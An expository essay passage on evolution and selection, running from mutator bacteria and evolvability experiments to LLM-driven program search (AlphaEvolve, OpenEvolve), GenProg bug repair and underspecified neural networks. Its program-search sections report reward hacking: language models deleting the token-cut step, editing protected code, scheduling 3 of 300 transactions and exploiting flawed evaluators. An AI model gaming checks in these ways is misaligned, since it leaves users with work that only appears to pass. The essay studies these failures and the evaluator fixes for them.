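Suppose 0.05 per cent of the cells in a flask are mutators, and each is 100 times as likely as an ordinary cell to produce the next mutation that takes over the population. The chance that a mutator will produce it is then about 5 per cent. Because these bacteria do not have sex, the repair defect stays with the successful mutation and spreads with it. After 14 takeovers, the chance that mutators have taken over at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent. Their takeover is hard to reverse, because even if mutators made up only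 half of the population, they would be 100 times as likely as the ordinary half to produce the next successful mutation.

The repair defect helped these lineages survive because it led to useful mutations sooner. It also ruined their ability to live on most other foods, which no one could have inferred from their growing success on glucose. If someone had switched the flasks to another sugar after 50,000 generations, several of the most successful populations might have died while populations that mutated more slowly survived.

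The bacteria also adapted to citrate, which was in the medium only because it binds traces of iron in a form that the cells can take up. *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* reports that several populations came to need citrate to grow at their best on glucose, although they could not use citrate as food.

### Bacteria that had to keep changing

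In Lenski's flasks, a high mutation rate is useful because there are still improvements to find. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, published in *Science* in 2025, Barnett, Meister and Rainey tested whether selection can also produce lineages that mutate in a particular useful direction. They used the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has two forms with visibly different colonies. One form makes a lot of cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of the liquid, and the other makes none. Each creates conditions in which the other does well. The mat gives non-producers something to colonise, and non-producers use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours cells that can form a mat at the surface.

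Barnett and colleagues started each lineage with one form and left it in a tube long enough for the other form to arise and multiply. They allowed six days for losing the mat and three for regaining it. They then spread a sample on a plate, picked a single colony of the new form and used it to start the next tube, in which the lineage had to change back. Because only one colony went forward each time, each change required a new mutation. If a lineage produced no colony of the required form, they counted it as extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

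Four groups of eight lineages, called metapopulations, evolved for about three years. In two of them, lineages with broken DNA repair took over, with mutation rates about 300 and 350 times as high as before. A third group died out when all its lineages failed at the 48th change. In the fourth, the general mutation rate stayed the same, but the lineages became much better at switching.

To find out why, the researchers sequenced 482 samples from this fourth group and put 548 mutations in order. The mutations affected 84 genes, and many led to dead ends. For example, a lineage that loses the mat by destroying the genes that make cellulose has little chance of making a mat again three days later. One regulatory gene that normally suppresses the mat gradually became the main site of change and accounted for 59 per cent of switches. More than half of those came from gaining or losing copies of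 a seven-letter DNA sequence, GGTGCCC, near the beginning of the gene.

Cells read a gene in groups of three letters. An extra copy of the seven-letter sequence shifts all the groups after it, so the protein no longer works and the cell makes a mat. If a descendant loses the extra copy, the gene works again and the mat disappears. Gaining two more copies also restores the gene, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three.

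Repeats also cause more mutations of the same kind. When a cell copies repeated DNA, the strands can slip out of line, leaving the new strand with one repeat too many or too few. This happens more often when there are more repeats. The common ancestor of the final lineages had no extra copies, and its gene shifted reading frame at three times the original rate. One extra copy raised the rate a further 150-fold, and with five it was more than 10,000 times the original. As changes of this kind became common, the proportion of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

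The threefold increase came first, after the gene and the DNA next to it had acquired 24 mutations, each of which had switched the form. Some weakened the protein. Others compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, until it did so 30 times as often as the ancestor. A gene also mutates more when the cell reads it more often. Each mutation spread because it produced the form that grew best in the tube at the time, not because it would make later switches easier.

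### Selection among lineages

Ordinary selection within a tube could not have favoured the repeats for their future value. A cell that starts to make a mat by gaining an extra repeat may grow no better over the next six days than one that does so by deleting the whole regulatory gene. The difference matters afterwards, when the lineage has to lose the mat again, because the extra repeat is easily reversible. Lineages that had inherited the first extra copy were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as lineages with any other mutation.

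The better lineages needed a way to multiply, in addition to the worse ones dying. A lineage with a 10 per cent chance of dying at every switch has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of surviving 80 switches. Barnett and colleagues calculated that all four groups would have died out early if successful lineages had not replaced the extinct ones. With replacement, a lineage that switched more reliably could leave several copies, which could then improve further. Lewontin's three conditions (variation, differential success and inheritance) therefore applied to whole lineages as well as to cells.

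Unlike the wet-year plants, Barnett's bacteria faced the equivalent of a dry year every few days, so a hidden difference between two lineages soon became visible.

The Max Planck Society's press release for the study, *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), describes the result as a challenge to the view that evolution operates without foresight. The title overstates the result, because the bacteria became ready for a change that their ancestors had already made dozens of times, and nobody tested them on a new one, such as an antibiotic. Barnett and colleagues write more cautiously that mutation "appears to anticipate" change. They compare the repeats to similar sequences in disease-causing bacteria, which repeatedly alter their surfaces and so escape the immune system.

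They did test whether the bacteria could adapt to faster switching. They started 32 lineages from a strain with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours for each change. Most lineages made the first change by losing the extra copy, which left the gene intact but much less mutable, and they all died out at the next change. The survivors descended from lineages that had added copies instead. After ten changes they had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16. The site could adjust to a new pace, but the two required forms were the same as before.

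An easily mutated gene had another benefit. Some switches in the fourth group came with a second mutation. In the six-day stage, this happened in 21 per cent of switches involving repeats but only 6 per cent of the others. Several of the second mutations raised fitness, one pair by about 40 per cent in the mat-forming type. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cells that switched early had more of the six days left to adapt to other features of the tube. This is the only part of the experiment in which being ready for a familiar change also helped with something else.

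The main weakness is that the useful repeats took over in only one of four groups. A second group might have found another local solution, or none. Barnett and colleagues also call their system of replacement "contrived". They think the closest natural cases are infections in which a few bacteria at a time must get past a host's defences, and they expect selection among lineages to be weaker in most other settings.

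### Can selection prepare a population for something new?

Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, ask whether evolution can produce adaptations for an environment that a population has never met. The conventional answer, they write, is "it cannot", because a benefit that has not yet occurred cannot affect who survives. They think this overlooks a familiar finding from machine learning, that a program can often handle new examples without seeing the future if they share a structure it learned from its training examples.

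Computer simulations had already given this idea some support. Populations that evolve towards a series of related goals can become quicker at reaching goals of that kind, and Parter and colleagues showed in 2008 that simulated RNA molecules and logic circuits could become better at reaching new ones. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) investigated when this does and doesn't happen.

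The simulated organisms resemble insects with four features, such as antennae, forewings, hindwings and a tail. Each feature consists of several traits and has two useful states, which can be thought of as present and absent. A network of genes turns an embryo into an adult, and the links in the network determine which traits tend to appear together. The population evolved towards three target insects in turn, spending a fixed number of generations on each. These three came from a family of eight targets, which combined the same features in different ways. The researchers then held the network fixed, started from thousands of random embryos and recorded which adults developed.

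An organism's fitness was

fitness = ½ × (1 + P·S/N) − λ × cost

P lists the adult's traits and S those of the current target, with each entry between −1 and +1. N is the number of traits, and P·S is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. If an adult with 16 fully developed traits matches the target in 12 and is opposite in four, P·S/N is (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5, and the first part of the fitness is 0.75. The cost depends on the links in the network, and its weight, λ, was zero in the first simulations.

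No rate of switching between the three targets led the networks to produce all eight insects in the family. When the target changed every two generations, the networks settled on a single insect that was a compromise between the three targets and matched none of them. When it changed every four million generations, they produced only the first target. When it changed every 40,000 generations, they could produce all three targets and, less often, three new members of the family.

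The simulations without a cost overfitted, a familiar problem in training neural networks. At first the evolving networks became better at producing both the three past targets and the whole family. Later they kept improving on the past targets but got worse on the family. For example, if forewings happened to occur with a tail in two of the three past targets, a link between them would help a little on average, but it would make an insect with forewings and no tail harder to produce.

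Kouvaris and colleagues then tried three remedies from machine learning. The first was to add random noise to the target in every generation, so that the networks could not fit its details exactly. This made the unseen insects somewhat more common, but it only postponed the overfitting. The second was a penalty proportional to the square of each link's strength, which favours weak links. It helped about as much as the noise, and the improvement lasted. The third was a penalty proportional to the strength itself, which favours having few links. With it, the networks produced all eight insects, including one they could not produce under the other conditions.

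The two penalties produce different results because they treat weak links differently. Removing a link of strength 0.1 lowers the squared penalty by 0.01 and the other by 0.1. The squared penalty therefore leaves many weak links in place, and in these simulations the weak links mostly represented coincidences among the three past targets. The strong links joined traits within a single feature, such as the parts of a wing, which belonged together in every member of the family.

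When the researchers fixed the networks and let the embryos evolve towards each of the eight targets, organisms from the third group adapted fastest. However, the networks overfitted if the strength of the cost, λ, was too small, and learned nothing useful about the targets if it was too large.

Unlike Barnett's bacteria, these populations did not need selection among lineages. The model follows a single typical genotype and replaces it whenever a mutant has higher fitness on the current target. A link whose penalty exceeds its contribution to fitness is an immediate disadvantage, so selection can remove it. Greater flexibility later is a side effect. Living cells face a similar penalty because they use energy to make the proteins with which genes regulate each other. It is unknown whether this penalty has the right strength in any real organism.

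The result also depends on the family of targets. All eight insects combine features that selection had already favoured, and because those features are independent of each other, a network with few links suits them. In a family where tails were useful only with hindwings, a strong preference for few links could remove a link that mattered. Wolpert made the same point about simplicity in general, and Kouvaris and colleagues agree that such preferences come with no guarantee. Their simulations answer Watson's question, but only for a narrow kind of novelty. Selection prepared the insects for new combinations of old parts, just as Berke's agents coped with new tasks of a familiar kind.

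### Simple environments and repeated runs

Lenski's bacteria lost unused abilities slowly, but that may be peculiar to life in well-stirred glucose. Leiby and Marx point out that microbes in other experiments have specialised within tens or hundreds of generations, in environments with several foods at once, different conditions in different places or a constant shortage of nutrients. A bacterium that competes for two foods at once may benefit from being worse at using one of them, whereas one that meets only glucose gains nothing by it. The slow losses in the flasks are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a butterfly in a meadow will lose an old preference, especially if it has two plants to choose between when laying its eggs.

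Sexual reproduction would also change the results. In Lenski's flasks, a mutator takes over because its descendants inherit its repair defect together with the useful mutation it produced. In animals, sex shuffles genes every generation and would soon separate the two, so a gene for frequent mutation would benefit much less from the improvements it caused.

Lenski and his colleagues also tried to repeat an extinction. In the population that evolved to eat citrate, a minority that could not eat it survived alongside the rest for more than 10,000 generations and then disappeared. Lenski's group revived frozen samples from two earlier dates and restarted 20 populations from each. The minority survived in all 40. Competition with the citrate-eaters therefore probably did not make its extinction inevitable, though the original record alone might have suggested that it did. Lenski suspects an accident,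 perhaps an impurity in the water, a mistake in preparing the medium or soap left in a flask.

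## Programs found by evolutionary search

Lenski can only guess what happened in that flask, but when computer programs evolve, most of their environment is also code, which researchers can read and correct before running the search again.

### One round of a genetic algorithm

The computer scientist John Holland developed genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s. A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that represents each candidate as a string of symbols, like a chromosome. It makes new candidates by joining parts of two parents and changing a few symbols at random.

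Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kilograms and wants the most valuable load she can make from six items.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Value | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

Each candidate is a string of six digits, one for each item, in which 1 means "pack it". The evaluator adds up the values of the packed items but gives a score of zero if together they weigh more than 10 kilograms. The search starts with four random strings.

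| String | Items packed | Weight (kg) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110000 | A, B | 9 | 15 |
| 001101 | C, D, F | 6 | 8 |
| 000101 | D, F | 3 | 4 |
| 100110 | A, D, E | 13 | 0 |

The algorithm keeps the two best strings as parents. It cuts both after the fifth digit and swaps the ends, which gives 110001 and 001100. Then it flips a random digit, here the second digit of 001100, to get 011100. The first child packs A, B and F, which weigh exactly 10 kilograms and score 16. The second packs B, C and D and scores 14. The scores of the two parents and two children average 13.25, up from 6.75 for the original four. Real searches use more candidates and repeat the process for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

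The cutting and flipping use no information about weights or values. That information comes only from the evaluator, which is why it plays the part of the environment. If the programmer had forgotten the weight limit, the overweight string 100110 would have scored 20 and become the best parent. The algorithm would have searched just as well as before, but after enough rounds it would pack all six items, which are worth 32 and weigh 21 kilograms, more than the hiker could lift.

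### One round with a language model

In more recent program searches, a language model writes the variants. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, including computer code. The best-known system that searches this way is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that its users supply a plain-language description of the problem, a simple initial program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. A search can run for several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

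OpenEvolve is a public system modelled on AlphaEvolve. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) built a version of it and describe one round in *Progress over Points*. The system picks a parent program from a database and puts it into a prompt, along with some of the best other programs, a few unusual ones, and the scores of all of them. The language model replies with changes to particular lines of the parent. The evaluator runs the changed program and stores it in the database with its score. The database is split into several "islands" so that one lineage does not take over too early, and good programs occasionally migrate between them.

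Scoring programs is often the slow part of a search, so many searches do it in stages. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) first checked that each program was valid code, then tried it on a small sample of the test, and scored it on a larger sample only if it did well enough. In their longest search, about 12 per cent of the variants reached the larger sample.

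A language model's changes are not blind in Campbell's sense. Given the hiker's problem, a model may recognise a textbook exercise and write the standard solution at the first attempt. In Simonton's formula, this counts as some prior knowledge of which ideas will be useful. A model can also rewrite any line it is allowed to change, including one that enforces a rule, whereas the hiker's algorithm could only change which items went into the bag.

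### A circuit for one chip

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported that he had evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of cells whose functions and connections an engineer can set with a string of bits. Thompson used 100 of the cells. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one and show the answer as a steady high or low voltage. He gave it no clock, which made the task hard, because a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second and one cycle of the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second. The evaluator played both tones to each of 50 candidates and measured the output. After about 5,000 generations, the best circuit distinguished the two tones perfectly.

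Thompson could hold most of the cells at a constant value without affecting the circuit. A few of the remaining cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. They presumably acted through some physical side effect, such as a disturbance of the power supply. When he loaded the same design into a different part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. The circuit worked only over a range of about 10°C, the range the population had experienced as it evolved.

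Engineers design circuits to work on every chip of a given type, so they avoid relying on the peculiarities of one. Thompson tested every candidate on the same patch of one chip, in one room, so the chip's peculiarities were as constant as the input tones. When Thompson moved the population to another part of the chip, a different member outperformed the previous best circuit and was nearly perfect. After 100 more generations there, the best circuit was perfect. Later, Thompson and Paul Layzell scored each candidate on several chips kept at different temperatures, and the circuits they evolved worked on all of them. The dependence on one chip therefore came from Thompson's original test rather than from evolution itself.

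### Repairs that passed the tests

GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Claire Le Goues and colleagues introduced in 2009, used evolution to repair faulty software. Programmers usually have a set of automatic tests for a program, and a bug shows up as a failed test. GenProg finds the statements that run during the failing test, then deletes some of them or inserts statements copied from elsewhere in the same program. Each altered program's score depends on how many tests it passes, and the search stops when one passes them all. In 2012 Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in widely used programs, at a cost of about $8 each.

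Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined GenProg's repairs in 2015. For 37 of the 55 bugs, the repaired programs did not give the right output even on the tests. Some of the scoring scripts had checked only whether a program reported finishing normally, not what it produced. GenProg had passed the tests for the other 18 bugs, and Qi and colleagues judged its repair correct for two of them.

Most of the repairs amounted to deleting something the program was supposed to do. If a program crashes when it opens a certain kind of file, removing the code that opens such files will stop the crash, and the program will pass its tests unless one of them opens a valid file of that kind. Qi and colleagues wrote a program called Kali that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct repairs as GenProg.

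How much a passed test proves depends on both the test and the source of the variants:

chance that a survivor is correct = c / (c + w)

Here c is the share of all variants that are correct and pass the tests, and w is the share that are wrong but still pass. If one edit in 10,000 repairs a bug and eight in 10,000 only satisfy the tests, a surviving variant has a one in nine chance of being correct. GenProg had the same rate for the bugs on which it passed the tests. A better test lowers w, and a better source of variants, such as a programmer who has read the bug report, raises c.

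Language models can read bug reports. In 2025, METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, gave 18 tasks from open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests in 38 per cent of cases, but METR judged that none of it was ready to go into the project as it stood. It often lacked documentation or tests of its own. In 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written patches for three projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also rejected some human-written patches that the projects had accepted.

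Those agents did not use evolutionary search, but keeping only the patches that pass the tests selects them with the same kind of evaluator that GenProg had. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard than Qi and colleagues did, because a patch can fix a bug and still be too untidy to accept. By either standard, passing the tests did not reliably show that a patch was worth using.

### Missing checks

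In 2020 Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of researchers' firsthand accounts of digital evolution. In one, an evaluator scored each program by comparing its output with the correct output, which was stored in files. One program deleted the files when it ran. The evaluator gave full marks when the files were missing, so that program and all its rivals got perfect scores, including many that were obviously broken.

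*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the collection to machine learning in general. Its 26 accounts, 16 of them new, cover the work of more than 100 researchers. Many concern trained agents that scored well without doing what their designers wanted. Others are welcome surprises, such as designs for quantum optics experiments that had seemed impossible. Dharna and colleagues chose surprising stories, so the collection shows that such failures occur in many fields, but not how often. Individual searches with published scores give a better idea of how much difference one missing check can make.

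Poudel and colleagues evolved programs to reduce the memory that language models use. While a model reads a prompt, it stores some numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. For a long prompt, this store, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. The evolved programs, called eviction policies, decide which tokens' numbers to discard. The researchers scored these policies on RULER, a set of tasks that mostly involve finding information in long texts.

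In four searches of 500 rounds each, Poudel and colleagues varied settings such as the number of islands and how adventurous the language model's changes were. Two of the winning policies scored 95.6 out of 100 when set to discard 88 per cent of the tokens, compared with 95.7 for the model with nothing discarded. These scores looked too good, and when the researchers checked, they found that both policies were keeping every token. The original code sorted the tokens so that the best came last, then dropped the rest. The language model had removed the step that dropped them. The evaluator didn't detect this because it never compared the number of tokens kept with the number allowed.

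With the cut restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, while an existing human-designed policy scored 69.2. When a policy keeps every token, its formula for ranking tokens doesn't affect its score, so selection doesn't favor good formulas over bad ones. That may be why two programs with identical scores performed so differently once the cut was restored. Similarly, Lenski's bacteria could lose abilities they didn't use without growing any worse on glucose.

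Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found a similar failure in a benchmark where programs schedule 300 database transactions to finish as fast as possible. The best program scored five times as well as the baseline by scheduling only three of the 300. On another task, programs had to find a cheap way to send data between cloud computing centres. The simulator took its prices from data that the program submitted, so a program could deliver everything and be charged only a fraction of the true cost.

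A search that tries more variants is more likely to find a fault like these. If one variant in 10,000 exploits a fault, the chance that at least one of 8,000 variants will do so is 1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. The search then makes more variants of the program that exploited the fault. In the worst of Oved and colleagues' scheduling runs, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick.

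Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Let the Barbarians In* that program search suits research on computer systems because solutions there are easy to verify. Their example was checking whether a load-balancing program schedules all its tasks. That check is indeed easy to write, but the transaction benchmark shows that someone still has to write it.

### When the score is the result

In mathematics, the evaluator can sometimes test exactly the property people want. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions and unknown in 11, where AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

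Checking this doesn't require trusting the program. AlphaEvolve's answer was a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates, and it is enough to show that

smallest distance between any two points ≥ largest distance of any point from the origin

Any two of the points form a triangle with the origin. By the condition, the side between the two points is at least as long as each of the other two, so the angle opposite it, at the origin, is the largest and must be at least 60 degrees. Moving every point along its line from the origin until it is two units away doesn't change these angles, so any two points are then at least two units apart. Spheres of radius 1 centred on them therefore all touch a central sphere of radius 1 and do not overlap. A computer can check the condition for all 175,528 pairs with whole-number arithmetic, without rounding.

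In the earlier formula, w is zero because no wrong arrangement passes the check. Any survivor is therefore correct, however the search produced it. The environment also cannot change, because the geometry of 11 dimensions is fixed. However, the check does not show that 594 spheres are impossible or explain why 593 fit.

Bäuerle and colleagues report that eleven mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months and have since published several papers on their findings. Mathematical evaluators can also have faults. Some programs raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of data, which the evaluation function mishandled. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore added a trial run before each search and a second AI system that checks the evaluator for known weaknesses.

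Engineering problems seldom allow a proof, so people have to test the design that survives the search where they mean to use it. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites that carried evolved radio antennas. The search had scored the designs in a simulator, and engineers built and measured the best ones before the launch. AlphaEvolve has also produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google tested the rule on recent workloads in a simulator, then used it across its data centres and measured the result. Google reports that the rule keeps an average of 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources from going to waste. That figure could change if the mix of jobs changes a great deal.

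Jin and colleagues worked on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model must reach a loss, or average prediction error, of 3.28 on a fixed set of texts. The evaluator supplied its own training data, test data and formula for the loss, and overrode any changes that a program made to them. After about 900 programs, the fastest acceptable one took 172.68 seconds, compared with the record at the time of 175.2 seconds. Its main idea was to store some large tables of numbers less precisely.

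Here the evaluator measured training time itself, and a program that trains faster on the same machine is useful for exactly that purpose. The database, however, ranked programs by

score = time per step × final loss

where lower is better. A program that was 10 per cent faster per step with a 5 per cent higher loss would rank ahead of its parent, although a loss of 3.44 fails the contest. Jin and colleagues avoided being misled by this because they also required a loss of 3.28. The gain of 1.4 per cent is small, and when someone picks the fastest of 900 timings, some of the winner's advantage may be luck, so a few repeat runs are worth more than the original record.

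Cheng and colleagues tried program search on ten problems in computer systems, usually for less than $30 a run. Most of their results come from simulators. One program spread work across processors as evenly as the existing software and ran 13 times as fast. Another placed AI models on processors at 20.9 per cent lower cost than a published method. None of the searches beat the published solution for sending data between cloud centres.

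### Held-out tasks

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) tested evolved harnesses on held-out tasks, which are tasks the search never uses. A harness is everything around a language model that turns it into an agent, such as its instructions, tools and the code that determines when it has finished. The agents had to write code that both worked and withstood an attack. On one benchmark, the researchers used 30 tasks for the search, held out 30 similar ones, and held out another 30 because they involved unfamiliar types of crash.

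The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, an evolved harness blocked the attack than the original did, averaged over three runs.

| What the search rewarded | Search tasks | Unfamiliar held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Working code only | +3.3 | −3.4 |
| Secure code only | +13.3 | +3.3 |
| Both, combined in one score | +20.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, as separate goals (Harmony Harness) | +36.6 | +20.0 |

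With 30 tasks, each is worth 3.3 points, so the first three results for unfamiliar tasks are each within about one task of no change. The contrast between the last two rows is much larger. Searching with the single combined score improved results on the search tasks, but none of that gain carried over to the unfamiliar ones. The final row does not isolate the effect of separate goals, because Harmony Harness also changed how the search edited the code and how the agent planned its work.

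In another comparison, Yu and colleagues counted how often code both worked and was secure. A harness rewritten as a whole to do well on the search tasks produced such code on 35.0 per cent of the held-out tasks, compared with 43.3 per cent for the original, unevolved harness. The rewritten harness had overfitted to the search tasks, as happened in the simulations of evolving insects.

Yu and colleagues also report scores of 100 per cent on the search tasks for working code, for secure code and for both together. They attribute these scores to reward hacking. The code was less secure than the scores indicated. They conclude that any rule for accepting variants, including their own, can be exploited if it uses only results from the search tasks.

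Held-out tasks help only while they stay out of the search. If researchers try twenty harnesses on the held-out tasks and publish the best one, those tasks become part of the evaluator. Held-out tasks also resemble the search tasks in whatever ways the researchers did not think to vary. For example, Poudel and colleagues tuned their best policy on one language model and one length of text, and it still beat five rival methods on a second model and on texts twice as long whenever it had to discard at least three quarters of the tokens. But these results came from RULER, which mainly tests finding information. On a test of understanding long documents, where the policy had to discard 83 per cent of the tokens, the model answered 18.7 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 26.4 per cent under a rival policy.

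### Restricting what the search can change

Another remedy is to stop the language model from editing the code that enforces the rules. Poudel and colleagues tried this in a longer search of 1,500 rounds. Comments in the program marked the part the model could edit, and the code that cut the list of tokens was outside that part. After 1,073 rounds, the best policy followed the rules and scored about 90.7 when discarding 83 per cent of the tokens. By round 1,264, it had been replaced by a program that scored 95.6, in which the language model had edited the protected code and again removed the cut.

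The comments had no effect because OpenEvolve did not reject changes outside the marked part, and its standard prompt did not tell the model about the marks. Poudel and colleagues' main solution was to count the tokens each policy keeps and treat a wrong count as an invalid result rather than a low score. The evaluator then catches the fault whichever line causes it.

Yu and colleagues enforced their limits in software. Before each edit, their system decided which folders the edit could change, and it undid anything written elsewhere. It also checked that a new harness kept all of its parent's self-tests, because deleting a failing test is the easiest way to get past it. When the researchers kept the goals, budget and starting point the same but replaced wholesale rewriting with separate edits to tools, skills and control code, success on held-out tasks rose from 35.0 to 58.3 per cent. Part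 of this gain may come from smaller changes being easier to get right, so the gain does not measure how much cheating the limits prevented.

Restrictions can also rule out good solutions. Jin and colleagues accept that by fixing the loss formula they excluded any genuine improvement to it.

### Evaluators that evolve too

A fixed evaluator may become too easy, or may miss a quality that people care about. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator improve during the search. "Red Queen" refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. In this system, AI agents edit their own code. Some agents write software, and others review it.

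The search runs in stages. In each, one reviewer stays fixed and grades all the programmers' work while rival reviewers evolve. At the end of the stage, the system compares the reviewers on a fixed set of examples that people have labelled, such as patches that real projects accepted or rejected. A rival replaces the fixed reviewer only if it does better on these examples. The system then erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, since scores from different reviewers are not comparable.

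On DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, the best programmer from the search with an evolving reviewer solved 82.1 per cent of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for the best from a search without a reviewer. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the figures were 71.7 and 69.9 per cent, and the search with the reviewer cost less. These comparisons show that adding an evolving reviewer helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the reviewer's evolution, because the other search had no reviewer and relied on the benchmark's own tests.

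Iacob and colleagues also evolved agents that write scientific papers, for which no automatic test exists. Reviewers that had also been rewarded for rejecting weak AI-written papers replaced reviewers that had accepted them. A separate panel of AI reviewers then accepted 40.5 per cent of the new writers' papers, up from 21.8 per cent. This does not show whether human reviewers would agree. Fixed, human-labelled examples limit how far the evolving reviewers can drift, but any fault in those examples becomes part of the environment in which everything else evolves.

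In a smaller experiment, Iacob and colleagues changed the task instead of the reviewer. Agents wrote reward formulas for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the search scored them on how well the robot learned to walk. The researchers then tested the evolved agents on a held-out task, writing formulas to teach the robot to jump. In five searches the walking task stayed the same, and in five others the robot also had to get past an obstacle that grew larger. Three of the five searches with the fixed task produced a robot that jumped, compared with all five of those with the obstacle. The average jumping scores were 0.306 and 0.365, respectively. Five searches per group is a small sample, but the result agrees with Thompson's experience of using several chips, in that survivors of a varied test coped better with something the test had not included.

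### How much of the credit belongs to selection

Before language models, researchers questioned how much evolution contributes to program search. In 2014, Yuhua Qi and colleagues replaced GenProg's genetic search for bug fixes with random edits to the original program, each made independently of the others. On 23 of 24 bugs, the random search needed fewer attempts to find a patch that passed the tests.

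Oved and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for language models. They ran each of three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. As a control, they asked the same language model to write 8,000 programs for each task from its description alone, without seeing earlier attempts, and kept the best.

Most earlier comparisons of this kind allowed both sides the same number of programs. That favours evolution, which uses more tokens per program because its prompts contain earlier programs and grow longer as the search goes on. An evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent one used 4,100 to 6,000. For the same money, a researcher could generate nearly six times as many independent programs.

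Oved and colleagues gave evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of tokens and removed programs that had exploited the evaluators. In 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, evolution's best score was at most 5 per cent higher than that of independent sampling, and in one of those it was slightly lower. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, it was 23 to 28 per cent higher. That problem asks for points arranged so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On the transaction-scheduling task, one system's apparent fivefold advantage shrank to 2 per cent once programs had to schedule all 300 transactions.

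The comparison may understate what evolution can do. Oved and colleagues had only 8,000 independent programs, so they could not continue the comparison beyond that number. At that point the evolutionary searches were still improving, while sampling had almost stopped improving on most of the tasks. The main results come from one language model, and tests with two others suggested that the size of the advantage depends on the model as well as the task. A gain of a few per cent can also matter a great deal, since AlphaEvolve's record for spheres in 11 dimensions was an improvement of less than 0.2 per cent.

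Independent sampling still involves selection, since the evaluator picks the best of thousands of programs. It meets two of Lewontin's three conditions, variation and differential success, but lacks inheritance, because no program builds on an earlier one. The results therefore show that inheritance added little on four of the five tasks. Success on those tasks came mostly from the language model, which could write good programs from the description alone, and from the evaluator, which identified them. In Campbell's view, much of the knowledge would already have existed. On the Heilbronn problem, however, small changes kept improving a good arrangement, and starting afresh lost those improvements.

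In most of these cases, then, a user could learn hardly more about a program from its surviving 200 rounds of evolution than from its coming first among a few thousand independent attempts. Either way, the evidence was the test it had passed.

The people who set up a search also deserve some of the credit. Poudel and colleagues' best policy ranks tokens by three measures of how much attention the language model pays to them. When their searches began from a program that used other measures, 2,000 rounds with varied settings never led to any of these three, although all were available. The researchers chose the three after reading earlier work and wrote them into a new starting program, which scored about 91.2 before any evolution. Evolution then adjusted the weights of the measures and raised the score by about 0.2.

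## Trained neural networks when conditions change

Gradient descent selects in a looser sense than evolution does, because it has no population of rivals. A network with millions of parameters can usually fit its training examples in many ways, which amount to different algorithms. Training rules out the ones that fit badly, but several that fit equally well may remain. Which one the network learns then depends on other things, such as the random starting values of its parameters or how easily gradient descent finds a particular rule.

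D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples of the familiar kind. One of their illustrations is a model of an epidemic with two adjustable numbers. β is how many people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D is how many days that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of

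β − 1/D

This is 0.2 if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the first weeks equally well. If nothing interrupts the epidemic, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is

1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD

which comes to 30 per cent for the first pair and 4.5 per cent for the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D from which gradient descent started. More accurate counts of early cases would not have helped, just as more wet years could not reveal the hardier strain of plant. A study of how long patients stay infectious would.

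### Equal scores, different errors

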